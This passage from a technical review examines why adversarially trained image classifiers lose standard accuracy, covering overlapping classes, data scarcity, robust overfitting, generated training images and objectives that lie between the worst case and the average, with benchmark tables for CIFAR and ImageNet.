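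The measurements do not show which premise real images satisfy, because in high dimensions, sampled inputs from different classes can be far apart even when the classes overlap. A sample from the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test. Among 50,000 inputs drawn from the numerical example above, any two from different classes will almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one of their 10,000 features, and a budget of 0.08 requires a separation of only 0.16. Yet no classifier for that distribution is both 99% accurate and more than 19% robust.

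Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not imply perfect accuracy on the underlying distribution, and they expect very similar images from different classes to be too rare to appear in test sets. They also argue that Tsipras and colleagues' theorem requires a budget of at least 2η, while typical budgets are far smaller than r. But η and r are different quantities, since η describes the distance between class averages along one weak feature and r describes the distance between individual images. In the sample just described, η is 0.04 and r is more than 2.

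Separation also concerns only the images in the data, not those an adversary can make from them. The classes in MNIST are far enough apart for a budget of 0.3, but when Tramèr and colleagues automatically altered digits within that budget, people gave 21% of them new labels. If such a change led people to relabel an image from the dataset, the classifier in Yang and colleagues' proof would still give the old label. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) takes the opposing view on overlap, arguing that uncertainty in the labels limits provable robust accuracy.

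In practice, the robust methods that Yang and colleagues tested lost accuracy. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training reached a standard accuracy of 93.8%, while adversarial training and two related methods reached between 83.5% and 85.6%. Yang and colleagues attribute the loss to the methods, particularly how poorly they generalise from limited data.

### How far a small budget moves the boundary

If classes overlap, the accuracy lost depends on how far the best robust classifier is from the Bayes classifier. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) called the difference between the two an open question. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) bounds this difference for two classes, unlimited data and classifiers of any shape.

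They show that, if the Bayes classifier's boundary is smooth, every input in a bounded region that either classifier assigns to class 1 lies within a constant times ε of an input that the other also assigns to class 1. If the boundary may have corners, the distance is at most a constant times √ε. The proof assumes that the probability densities of the two classes are continuous and that their difference grows at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary.

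Close to the boundary, both labels are almost equally likely, so a wrong choice there reduces accuracy only slightly. If the boundary is smooth, the conditions imply that the standard accuracy lost in a bounded region shrinks in proportion to ε². The constants depend on the data and can grow with the number of dimensions, so we can't tell from the theorem whether ε = 8/255 is small for photographs.

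Morris and colleagues describe the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues as a result about linear classifiers, although it covers all classifiers. The two results are still compatible, because the first feature in the Tsipras construction takes only two values and so has no density. The conflict between accuracy and robustness in that construction also begins only at a perturbation budget of 2η.

### Comparing the model with the truth at the perturbed input

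Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, trace the conflict to the target that the worst-case loss sets for the model. Write p(·|x) for the true probabilities of the classes at x and p_θ(·|x) for the model's. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from P to Q, Σ P log(P/Q), is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. Pang and colleagues write the usual objective as

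$$R_{\text{usual}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x)}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot|x')\big)\Big]$$

This asks the model to give the probabilities of x at every x′ in B(x). Their replacement, the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), changes one symbol:

$$R_{\text{SCORE}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x)}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot|x')\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot|x')\big)\Big]$$

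The model now has to match the true probabilities at x′ itself. A model that matches them everywhere has a SCORE of zero, so the true probabilities are always optimal. In the two-point example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the formulas rank the models in opposite orders.

| Model's probabilities at a, b | R_usual | R_SCORE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6 (the truth) | 0.27 | 0 |
| 0.75, 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

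#### The bound and the account of overfitting

Pang and colleagues relate the two objectives by replacing the KL divergence with a distance D that obeys the triangle inequality. Let C be the average, over inputs, of the largest distance between the true probabilities at x and those at any x′ in B(x). Then

$$|R_{\text{usual}}-C|\;\le\;R_{\text{SCORE}}\;\le\;R_{\text{usual}}+C$$

The constant C measures how much the truth varies within the perturbation sets, and training cannot change it. The upper bound implies that reducing a large worst-case loss also limits the SCORE. Once the worst-case loss R_usual falls below C, the model is smoother than the truth, and the lower bound becomes C − R_usual, which grows as the worst-case loss falls further.

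If D is the difference in the probability of class 1, C is 0.3 in the example. The true probabilities have a worst-case loss of 0.3 and a SCORE of zero. The model that gives 0.75 at both inputs halves the worst-case loss to 0.15 but has a SCORE of 0.15, the lowest value the bound allows. If the true probabilities do not vary within any B(x), C is zero and the two objectives are equal.

Pang and colleagues illustrate the turning point with a one-dimensional problem whose true probabilities they chose. With the Euclidean distance, C was about 0.12. The worst-case loss and the SCORE both fell for roughly the first 100 training steps. Once the worst-case loss dropped below 0.12, it kept falling while the SCORE began to rise.

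They offer this as an explanation of robust overfitting, but it is not conclusive and fits only part of what happens on images. In the one-dimensional problem, the usual objective kept improving and only the SCORE got worse. In robust overfitting, robust accuracy on test images falls even by the usual measure, so the gap between training and test data must also matter. Nobody can compute C for photographs, so it is hard to check whether the decline starts where the theory predicts.

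#### What changes in training

Minimising the SCORE directly requires the true probabilities at x′ and their gradient with respect to the input, which a training set does not supply. Pang and colleagues tried to estimate the gradients with a generative model, but the estimates were too noisy to use.

They therefore return to the usual objective, which bounds the SCORE from above, and change only its loss. Plain distances trained poorly, so they chose the squared error between the two sets of probabilities. This does not remove the fault they identified, because in the two-point example the squared error also has its minimum at 0.75 for both inputs. The improvement in their experiments may come from another property of the loss, such as its upper limit, which stops an example the model cannot fit from dominating the total as it can with cross-entropy.

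The squared error was tested both in ordinary adversarial training and in TRADES, a method that adds a penalty when the outputs for the original input x and the perturbed input x′ differ. WideResNet-70-16 is a much larger network than ResNet-18. All figures are for CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Network and method | Loss | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
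| ResNet-18, adversarial training | KL | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | squared error | 82.1% | 49.4% |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | KL | 81.5% | 49.1% |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | squared error | 83.5% | 49.4% |
| WideResNet-70-16, TRADES | KL | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| WideResNet-70-16, TRADES | squared error | 88.6% | 63.7% |

The large network gained 1.6 points of standard accuracy (calculated from unrounded figures) and lost almost no robustness. But its two rows differ in training length and batch size as well as in the loss. The KL version is an earlier result by Rebuffi and colleagues, who trained for 800 passes over the data with batches of 1,024 images. Pang and colleagues trained for 400 passes with batches of 512, and expected longer training with larger batches to improve their method further.

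The weight on the TRADES penalty also has a large effect on standard accuracy. On a smaller WideResNet trained with the squared error, lowering this weight from 6 to 2 raised standard accuracy from 86.6% to 89.3%, while accuracy under AutoAttack stayed between 60.1% and 61.1%. The large squared-error network in the table used a weight of 4, so some of its gain may come from the weight rather than the new loss.

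The ResNet-18 comparison is more reliable because each figure averages five runs, although the two losses used different learning rates. Squared error added about one percentage point of robust accuracy in adversarial training and two points of standard accuracy in TRADES. These gains are useful, but most of the gap with ordinary training remains.

#### Whether the label belongs to the original input

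SCORE assumes that the right answer depends only on the input the model receives. This assumption suits a task in which people judge images by their appearance, but not malware detection, where a malicious program remains malicious after an attacker rewrites it to look harmless.

In the two-point case with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the model with a SCORE of zero is the Bayes classifier, which recovers the 75% standard accuracy. But an adversary who swaps the inputs after their labels are fixed defeats it every time. Suggala and colleagues resolve the conflict similarly, by not counting a perturbation as adversarial if it changes the reference label. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) also measures such perturbations separately. These definitions remove the trade-off only if the perturbed input has a new correct label,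 and the loss of robustness remains if the old label still applies.

For evaluation, Pang and colleagues assume that the most probable label is constant within B(x). The 0-1 version of the SCORE then equals the usual worst-case error, so they can test their models with AutoAttack, without a new benchmark. But the assumption weakens their explanation of the lost accuracy. If the most probable label never changes within B(x), the Bayes classifier already has the lowest worst-case error. With two classes and unlimited data, even the exact minimiser of the worst-case cross-entropy predicts the right labels, as it did for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The loss of standard accuracy must then come from cases where the most probable label does change within B(x), or from limits on the model, the search or the data. Pang and colleagues expect some trade-off to remain when training data are scarce.

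## Accuracy lost because data are limited

The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classifies every training image correctly, even under attack. On test images, its standard accuracy is 87.3% and its robust accuracy is 45.8%. Raghunathan and colleagues conclude that the network is flexible enough and that the problem is generalising from the training images to new ones. The perfect training fit raises the possibility that adversarial training loses accuracy even where accuracy and robustness do not conflict, although fitting 50,000 images does not prove that the same network could fit the whole distribution.

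### A staircase that both methods would learn

Raghunathan and colleagues constructed a problem of this kind. The input is a number, and the right answer is the nearest whole number. The training targets are the right answers plus random noise. Most inputs are whole numbers, and a small share lie a distance ε < ½ above or below one. B(x) contains the whole number nearest to x and the two points at distance ε from that whole number, so the adversary never changes the right answer. A graph of the right answers looks like a staircase, with a flat step around each whole number.

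With unlimited data and a squared-error loss, ordinary and adversarial training both find this staircase:

1. The staircase is constant on each B(x), so its worst-case loss equals its ordinary loss.
2. No function has a lower ordinary loss than the staircase.
3. The worst-case loss of any function is at least as high as its ordinary loss.
4. The staircase therefore has the lowest worst-case loss too.

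With few examples, ordinary and adversarial training give different answers. Suppose both fit a smooth curve with a very small penalty on its curvature, the training set contains only the inputs 0 and 1, there is no noise, and ε = 0.25. Ordinary training fits a straight line through the two points. Adversarial training requires a curve that equals 0 at −0.25, 0 and 0.25, and 1 at 0.75, 1 and 1.25. The least curved such function climbs steeply in the middle and has a slope of only 0.13 at 1.25.

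| Input | Right answer | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.25 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 1.37 |

The straight line is wrong only at the rare points between whole numbers, and only by 0.25. The other curve is right at every permitted neighbour of the training inputs, but flattening it around 1 removed the slope it needed to reach the right answer at 2. Changing a smooth curve's slope at one point also changes its values further along, and there is no training example at 2 to correct the error.

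In simulations by Raghunathan and colleagues, adversarial training had higher test error than standard training when examples were few. The difference shrank as the sample grew, and eventually adversarial training did better. A large sample contains every whole number, so the adversarially trained curve has a step at each one and fits the rare points nearby even before any appear in the data.

The example depends on a very simple function happening to be right on nearly all the data. When Raghunathan and colleagues made the right answer 0 everywhere, the robust function was as simple as the ordinary one, and adversarial training had lower error than ordinary training because it averaged out some of the noise. Adversarial training also had lower test error on MNIST, especially with few training images. Tsipras and colleagues had reported lower accuracy from adversarial training on MNIST, which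 Raghunathan and colleagues attributed to a poor choice of initial weights that slowed training.

CIFAR-10 behaves more like the staircase. Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks on between a fortieth of the dataset and all of it, and adversarial training reduced standard accuracy less as the sample grew. They extrapolate that more data should eliminate the loss of accuracy. This is a bold extrapolation from curves that stop at 50,000 images, and the experiment used budgets of only 1/255 to 4/255, at most half the usual size.

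### How many more examples robustness needs

The staircase concerns standard accuracy, whereas Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, worked out how many examples a learner needs for robust accuracy. They used a model simple enough for exact bounds. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each of the d features follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the vector of means is yθ*, where θ* has Euclidean length √d. If σ is at most a certain constant times d^(1/4), a single example is enough for a standard classification error of 1%. The learner uses yx, the example's feature vector x multiplied by its label, as the weights of a linear classifier.

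The number n of examples needed for a low robust error satisfies

$$\frac{c}{\log d}\;\le\;\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}\;\le\;c'$$

where c and c′ are constants. The upper bound comes from averaging yx over the examples, and holds for budgets up to ¼ that are not too close to zero. The lower bound covers every learning algorithm. With fewer examples than that, the expected robust error is almost 50%, no better than giving every input the same answer.

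The table gives the averaging method's errors for an example with a million features, each with mean +1 or −1, where σ = 20 and ε = ¼.

| Examples | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | almost 100% |
| 10 | almost 0% | 98% |
| 20 | almost 0% | 17% |
| 30 | almost 0% | 0.1% |

This happens because an adversary can reduce a linear classifier's margin by ε‖w‖₁. With one example, each weight is +1 or −1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 20. Most of this noise cancels when the classifier adds up the features of a new input, so the average margin is still about 1 million. The adversary's effect, however, depends on the absolute values of the weights, which do not cancel. They add up to about 16 million, so with ε = 1/4 the adversary can reduce the margin by about 4 million, four times its average size. Averaging 30 examples reduces the sum to about 3 million, so the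 adversary can remove only three quarters of the margin.

A classifier that used θ* itself as its weights would make almost no errors with or without the adversary, so the robust error is due to the shortage of examples. This shortage gets worse as the dimension d grows. Going from the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image to the 150,528 of a typical ImageNet input multiplies √d by seven, while one example still suffices for standard accuracy.

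Real images do not follow the Gaussian model, and a second model of Schmidt and colleagues shows that the extra data needed for robustness depend on the distribution. In this model, every feature is either +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust than to reach standard accuracy. But a classifier that first rounds each feature to +1 or −1 needs no extra examples, because rounding removes small perturbations. MNIST resembles this model because its pixels are nearly black and white, and adding a rounding layer sharply reduced the number of MNIST images needed for robustness. Rounding does not help in this way with colour photographs. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, robust accuracy kept improving with more training images after standard accuracy had levelled off.

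### Robust overfitting

If adversarial training is short of data, we should expect it to overfit. *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) found that it does. They ran PGD training on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes over the data, cutting the learning rate tenfold after 100 passes and again after 150. Robust accuracy on test images jumped after the first cut and then declined, while the loss on perturbed training images kept falling. They saw the same pattern on SVHN, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The overfitting surprised people because ordinarily trained image classifiers can usually train for a long time without harm.

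In experiments by Robey and colleagues, robust accuracy under PGD training fell 6.4 points from the best checkpoint to the last, while standard accuracy fell only half a point. Robust overfitting therefore explains little of the standard accuracy lost in adversarial training.

The remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on held-out images. Rice and colleagues also tried regularisation and data augmentation, but none of these methods did much better on its own. On RobustBench, their early-stopped network has 85.3% standard and 53.4% robust accuracy, compared with 84.9% and 53.1% for TRADES. Their network is larger, so the comparison is not exact, but the similar results suggest that some apparent improvements in method came from stopping training at a better time.

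Researchers disagree about the cause, and each explanation suggests a different experiment. One explanation is the shortage of data. Two others, already described, come from Pang and colleagues (SCORE) and from Robey and colleagues (margin-based training). A fourth possible explanation is that the network memorises labels that are too confident for perturbed images.

| Proposed cause | What should stop the decline | Evidence so far |
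|---|---|---|
| Too few distinct images | New images, with the same adversary and loss | Long runs on generated images keep improving |
| A target smoother than the truth | A different target, even when images are unlimited | In a one-dimensional problem, training on the usual worst-case loss kept lowering that loss but eventually moved the model away from the true probabilities |
| Training points that cause no mistakes | A different adversary, with the same images | The margin attack cut the decline from 6.4 points to 0.2 |
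| Overconfident labels | Softer labels, with the same images and adversary | Label smoothing reduces the decline |

In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches, on CIFAR-10 plus 50 million generated images. They used no early stopping, and tripling the length of training still raised robust accuracy from 71.3% to 72.5%. They also cite earlier work in which label smoothing (moving part of each label's probability to the other classes) helped prevent robust overfitting without extra data.

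These causes don't exclude one another. A shortage of images may reduce accuracy only in combination with a particular adversary or with hard labels, which would explain why several unrelated remedies work. A cleaner experiment would vary the adversary, the labels and the number of distinct images separately, and include runs in which no image appears twice. A network cannot memorise images it is trained on only once, so a late decline in those runs would have to come from the objective. Wu and colleagues came fairly close to this condition, and their results are evidence that the objective alone is not enough to cause the decline.

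### Unlabelled and generated images

The staircase suggests a cheap way to get more data. A straight line through a few labelled points already gives the right answer at whole numbers that the training set lacks, so it can label them for the adversarial learner. This is robust self-training:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled data.
2. Use its predictions as labels ("pseudo-labels") for a large set of unlabelled inputs.
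3. Run adversarial training on both sets together.

With 1,000 unlabelled points, this brought the staircase learner's standard error close to that of ordinary training and lowered its robust error. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) applied the method to CIFAR-10, using half a million unlabelled photographs and a variant of TRADES. Their network has 89.7% standard and 59.5% robust accuracy on RobustBench, compared with 84.9% and 53.1% for TRADES without the extra photographs. The extra data improved both figures, which would be impossible if the two objectives purely conflicted.

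Later work replaced photographs with images from diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. RobustBench results for the WideResNet-70-16 architecture show the progress.

| Images added to CIFAR-10 | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| 1 million generated (2021) | 88.5% | 64.2% |
| 100 million generated (2021) | 88.7% | 66.1% |
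| 50 million generated (2023) | 93.3% | 70.7% |

The last row is from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023), which used a newer generator and beat the 2021 result with half as many images. Image quality therefore seems to matter more than quantity, although the training recipes also differ.

Wu and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison. They trained the same transformer for the same length of time and varied only the mix of real and generated images.

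| Share of generated images | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

Generated images added 17 points to both measures. Transformers need more data than convolutional networks, so the effect is probably larger here than it would be for a WideResNet. The network does slightly better with no real images than with half of them real, which is odd because the generator learned from the same 50,000 photographs and cannot have added new facts about the world. The generator probably provides a good approximation of what lies between the training images, which a classifier doesn't learn from the photographs alone. "Too few examples" therefore describes the problem only roughly, since a better learner might have managed with the original set.

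In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), Wang, Li and colleagues trained on over a billion real images from the web. To reduce computation, they first used shrunken images with a one- or two-step attack, then briefly used full-size images with three steps. Web images have captions instead of class labels, so the network learned to match each perturbed image to its caption. On ImageNet, a network with a billion parameters reached 83.9% standard accuracy and 71.0% robust accuracy at 4/255, the usual budget for that dataset.

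That result reflects the combined effect of more data, a larger network and longer training. Wang and colleagues separated the effects of two of these factors in a smaller transformer attacked with 20 steps of PGD.

| Training set | Images processed in the first stage | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1.3 million images | 256 million | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| With ImageNet-21K, about 13 million images | 256 million | 75.8% | 56.1% |
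| With ImageNet-21K, about 13 million images | 789 million | 77.2% | 58.3% |

Training on ten times as many distinct images added only about a point to each measure when the length of training stayed the same. Longer training on the larger set added more, but preliminary runs on the original ImageNet showed diminishing gains from longer training. Extra data may therefore help largely because it lets models keep benefiting from longer training.

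### How much of the gap remains

The network of Bartoldson and colleagues, trained with 300 million generated images, ranks first on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks it first in June 2026. Bunzel lists a higher figure, 75.28%, for MeanSparse, which modifies the same network to suppress small variations in its internal features. That figure comes from AutoAttack alone. An attack adapted to the modification lowers it to 73.10%, below the original network's 73.71%.

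The next table compares the leading results with the best standard accuracy that Bunzel found for models without adversarial training. The budgets are 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Dataset | Robust model | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | First on RobustBench | 93.7% | 73.7% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wu and colleagues | 95.8% | 75.0% | 99.5% |
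| CIFAR-100 | First on RobustBench | 75.2% | 42.7% | 96.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Wu and colleagues | 82.5% | 44.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | First on RobustBench (MeanSparse) | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |
| ImageNet | Wang and colleagues | 83.9% | 71.0% | 91.0% |

Wu and colleagues ran AutoAttack themselves, as did Wang and colleagues, who used 5,000 test images. The ImageNet figure for MeanSparse may be too high, since adapted attacks lowered its results on both CIFAR datasets by more than two points. On RobustBench, robust accuracy is lowest on CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 for CIFAR-10. Scarce data could explain this, but telling 100 classes apart is also a harder task.

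Comparing a robust model with the best ordinary one overstates the accuracy lost to adversarial training, because the ordinary models often have better architectures. Bunzel reports 96.0% accuracy for one common network, WideResNet-28-10, after ordinary training. The same architecture reaches 92.4% after adversarial training with 20 million generated images. This loss of 3.6 points is less than half the 7.9 points that Mądry and colleagues measured in 2017, though it would probably be larger if the ordinary network had also been trained on the generated images.

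The difference between standard and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has fallen from 43 points for the 2017 network to 20 for the current leader. Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling law predicts further gains in robust accuracy from more data and larger networks, but more data will not fix the failures on images that the attack has made unrecognisable to people.

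## Worst case or average over the perturbations

Even with more training data, the min-max objective counts only the highest-loss perturbation of each image, even if that perturbation would almost never occur by chance.

The worst-case loss is suited to an opponent who can search B(x) for a mistake, since one mistake is enough, but not to random sensor noise in a camera. A network that misclassifies 1% of the perturbations of every image labels 99% of the noisy images correctly, but its robust accuracy is zero.

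Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021) argue in *Robustness between the worst and average case* that people probably want something between the worst case and the average. Random samples are rarely good adversarial examples, so the average loss barely reflects small regions of high loss. The maximum loss, however, can depend entirely on events too rare to matter. If the perturbations follow a normal distribution, which has no outer limit, the worst one can be arbitrarily far from x.

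### Objectives between the average and the maximum

An intermediate objective needs a probability distribution μ over the perturbations, usually the uniform one. Rice and colleagues use the q-norm of the loss:

$$\|L\|_q=\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mu}\big[L(\theta,x+\delta,y)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}$$

At q = 1 this is the average loss, and as q grows it approaches the maximum.

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) uses a quantile instead. It sets a tolerance ρ and takes the smallest value that the loss exceeds on at most a fraction ρ of the perturbations. For the 0-1 error, an input counts as a failure only if the model misclassifies more than a fraction ρ of its perturbations.

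Suppose the loss is 0.1 on 99% of an input's perturbations and 3.0 on the other 1%.

| Objective | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Average (q = 1) | 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 3.0 | 0.13 |
| 2-norm | (0.99 × 0.1² + 0.01 × 3.0²)^(1/2) | 0.32 |
| 10-norm | (0.99 × 0.1¹⁰ + 0.01 × 3.0¹⁰)^(1/10) | 1.89 |
| 95% quantile (ρ = 0.05) | at least 95% of losses are no higher than this | 0.1 |
| Mean of the worst 5% | (0.01 × 3.0 + 0.04 × 0.1) / 0.05 | 0.68 |
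| Maximum | | 3.0 |

The quantile would still be 0.1 if the loss on the bad 1% rose to 300. But ρ has a plain meaning, whereas nobody can say in advance what q = 10 implies for the number of mistakes. The quantile also distinguishes between cases with the same average error. Suppose the average error is 1%. If the network misclassifies 1% of the perturbations of every image, no image fails at a tolerance of 1%. If it instead misclassifies every perturbation of 1% of the images and none of the perturbations of the rest, 1% of images fail.

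Quantiles are hard to minimise with gradients, so Robey and colleagues minimise the mean of the worst fraction ρ of the losses, known in finance as the conditional value at risk (CVaR). The CVaR is the tightest convex upper bound on the quantile. Their algorithm draws random perturbations of each image, estimates the threshold that the worst fraction exceeds, and lowers the losses above it. In the example, the CVaR is 0.68 where the quantile is 0.1, because the CVaR includes the bad 1%.

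### How rare the worst perturbations are

Rice and colleagues estimated several q-norms for CIFAR-10 networks, using uniformly distributed perturbations of up to 0.03 per pixel value. The table gives average losses on test images.

| Training inputs | Average | 10-norm | 100-norm | 1,000-norm | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged images | 0.45 | 0.84 | 2.72 | 4.99 | 18.14 |
| Random perturbations | 0.41 | 0.55 | 1.49 | 3.14 | 14.24 |
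| PGD adversarial examples | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.41 |

The choice of q decides which network looks best. The PGD-trained network has the highest average loss but the lowest 100-norm.

Even the 1,000-norm of the loss is far below the loss PGD finds, so the worst perturbations must be extremely rare. If an image has a 1,000-norm of 5, the share of its perturbations with a loss of 10 or more is at most (5/10)^1000, or about 10^−301. Random sampling will almost certainly never find one, but a gradient search can find one in a few steps.

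That rarity also makes large norms hard to estimate. With 500 random draws, Rice and colleagues estimated the ordinary network's 1,000-norm at only 1.22. The figure of 4.99 comes from a sampler that follows the gradient and moves gradually from uniform draws towards perturbations with high loss. This sampler takes so many steps that they found it difficult to use for training on CIFAR-10.

A theorem by Robey and colleagues shows how much a small tolerance ρ relaxes the task. The data are two classes that follow bell curves with the same spread, and the perturbations fill a ball of Euclidean radius ε. The best linear classifier for the quantile objective is also the best against a worst-case adversary with a smaller budget, equal to the distance from the ball's centre to a plane that cuts off a share ρ of its volume. In 3,072 dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume lies close to any plane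 through its centre, so a tolerance of 1% reduces the budget to about 4% of ε, and even a tolerance of one in a million reduces it to about 9%.

Robey and colleagues present the result as an advantage, since the accuracy lost to this kind of robustness vanishes as the dimension grows. This happens because the classifier has to withstand only a small fraction of the original perturbation budget.

### Accuracy under noise and under attack

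They then compared the objectives on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The last column gives the share of test images for which the network classified at least 99% of random perturbations correctly.

| Training | Standard accuracy | Random perturbations | PGD attack | At least 99% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 91.3% | 1.3% | 79.2% |
| Random perturbations | 94.2% | 91.2% | 1.1% | 79.2% |
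| q-norm | 85.1% | 84.4% | 3.2% | 74.8% |
| CVaR | 93.8% | 93.8% | 0.7% | 88.6% |
| PGD | 84.4% | 84.2% | 47.1% | 82.3% |

CVaR training is clearly the best of these methods for random noise, but it gives no protection against an attack except on MNIST. Even there, its accuracy under PGD is only 26.0%, compared with 94.5% for PGD training. The q-norm does badly on CIFAR-10 by every measure, though this may be because it is hard to estimate during training rather than because of the objective itself.

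*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 229 trained networks, found that training on random perturbations helps against random perturbations, contrary to the odd result above. Its scores for random noise cover only images that the network classified correctly before the noise was added, which hides any loss of standard accuracy. The last two columns below multiply those scores by standard accuracy, which gives roughly the share of all noisy images that the network classifies correctly. The networks in the table are ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10.

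| Training | Standard accuracy | AutoAttack | Uniform noise up to 0.03 | Uniform noise up to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 92.6% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 0.0% | 93.3% | 66.4% |
| CVaR | 89.9% | 0.0% | 88.7% | 61.4% |
| PGD | 83.8% | 46.3% | 83.5% | 79.5% |

The multiplied scores do not support *PRBench*'s suggestion that there may be little practical need for special methods against random noise. *PRBench* bases this suggestion on the unmultiplied scores, where PGD training leads noise training by 99.6% to 99.1% at the smaller noise level. In the multiplied scores, noise training beats PGD training by almost ten points at the noise level used in training. PGD training holds up much better when the noise is four times as large, but a network trained on Gaussian noise gets 79.6% of images right at that level, about the same as PGD training, and keeps a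 standard accuracy of 93.3%.

CVaR also beats plain noise training in one of the two papers and loses to it in the other. In *PRBench* it takes 61 seconds per pass over the data, compared with three for plain noise training. For random noise of a known kind and size, it seems sensible to try training on that noise first.

### Probabilistic adversarial training

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, September 2026) proposes a method that generates training examples by sampling. The method starts from two probability distributions over images. One is a normal distribution centred on the original image x. The other gives each image x′ a density proportional to e^(cL(x′)), where L is the loss and c is a positive constant, so images with a high loss get more weight. The product of the two gives more weight to images that are both close to x and likely to fool the model.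 Pushing the two distributions apart should make such images rarer.

They measure the separation as the KL divergence from the normal distribution to the high-loss distribution, minus log Z, where Z is the constant that makes the high-loss density add up to one. They prove that raising this quantity raises a lower bound on the share of random perturbations that the model classifies correctly.

The quantity equals a constant minus c times the average loss under the normal distribution, so the ideal objective is the average loss under random noise. As with the worst-case loss, a low average means the model can make only a few mistakes.

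In practice, the training does not average over noise:

1. For each image in a batch, start from random pixel values and take 100 gradient steps towards an image that is close to the original and has a high loss, adding a little noise at each step.
2. Compute the loss at the result, using the original label.
3. Weight each example in proportion to e^(−βL), so that those with the highest losses count for less.
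4. Update the model to lower the weighted loss.

With β = c and many samples per image, the weights would exactly cancel the preference for high losses and leave the average. The experiments used c = 0.42 and β = 0.001, with one sample per image. An example whose loss is higher by 5 then still gets 99.5% of the weight. Zhang and colleagues show that, apart from a slight reweighting of the images, this amounts to minimising a soft maximum:

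$$R_\lambda=\frac{1}{\lambda}\log \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[e^{\lambda L(\theta,x+\delta,y)}\big],\qquad \lambda=c-\beta$$

R_λ rises from the average loss towards the maximum as λ grows. For the neighbourhood with losses of 0.1 and 3.0, R_λ is 0.16 at the paper's setting of λ = 0.419 and 2.54 at λ = 10.

The actual training is probably closer to the maximum than the 0.16 figure implies. The proof assumes exact sampling, but the experiments used much less noise than the standard sampling formula specifies. At their step size of 0.3, the formula gives random moves of about 0.77 in each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and they used 0.001. With so little noise, the procedure is mostly a gradient search for a high loss with a penalty on distance.

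Zhang and colleagues report that their method is more accurate under random perturbations than six others, for two network types on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Their scores exceed standard accuracy, so these scores too must exclude images that the network misclassified before noise was added. The table applies the same multiplication as before to the ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-10. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the network's outputs for an original image and an adversarial neighbour, although such penalties can also use random neighbours.

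| Training | Standard accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | Noise scale 0.1 | Noise scale 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 82.0% | 45.8% | 78.1% | 63.2% |
| Clean logit pairing | 83.2% | 44.1% | 79.4% | 65.6% |
| Probabilistic adversarial training | 82.4% | 32.5% | 78.8% | 66.5% |
| The same without weights | 83.0% | 32.2% | 78.7% | 66.2% |

By this measure, the new method leads at the larger noise scale but not at the smaller one, and the same is true of the other three combinations of network and dataset. The weights make little difference here, but for the larger network on CIFAR-100 they raise the unmultiplied score at a noise scale of 0.2 from 64.0% to 67.1%.

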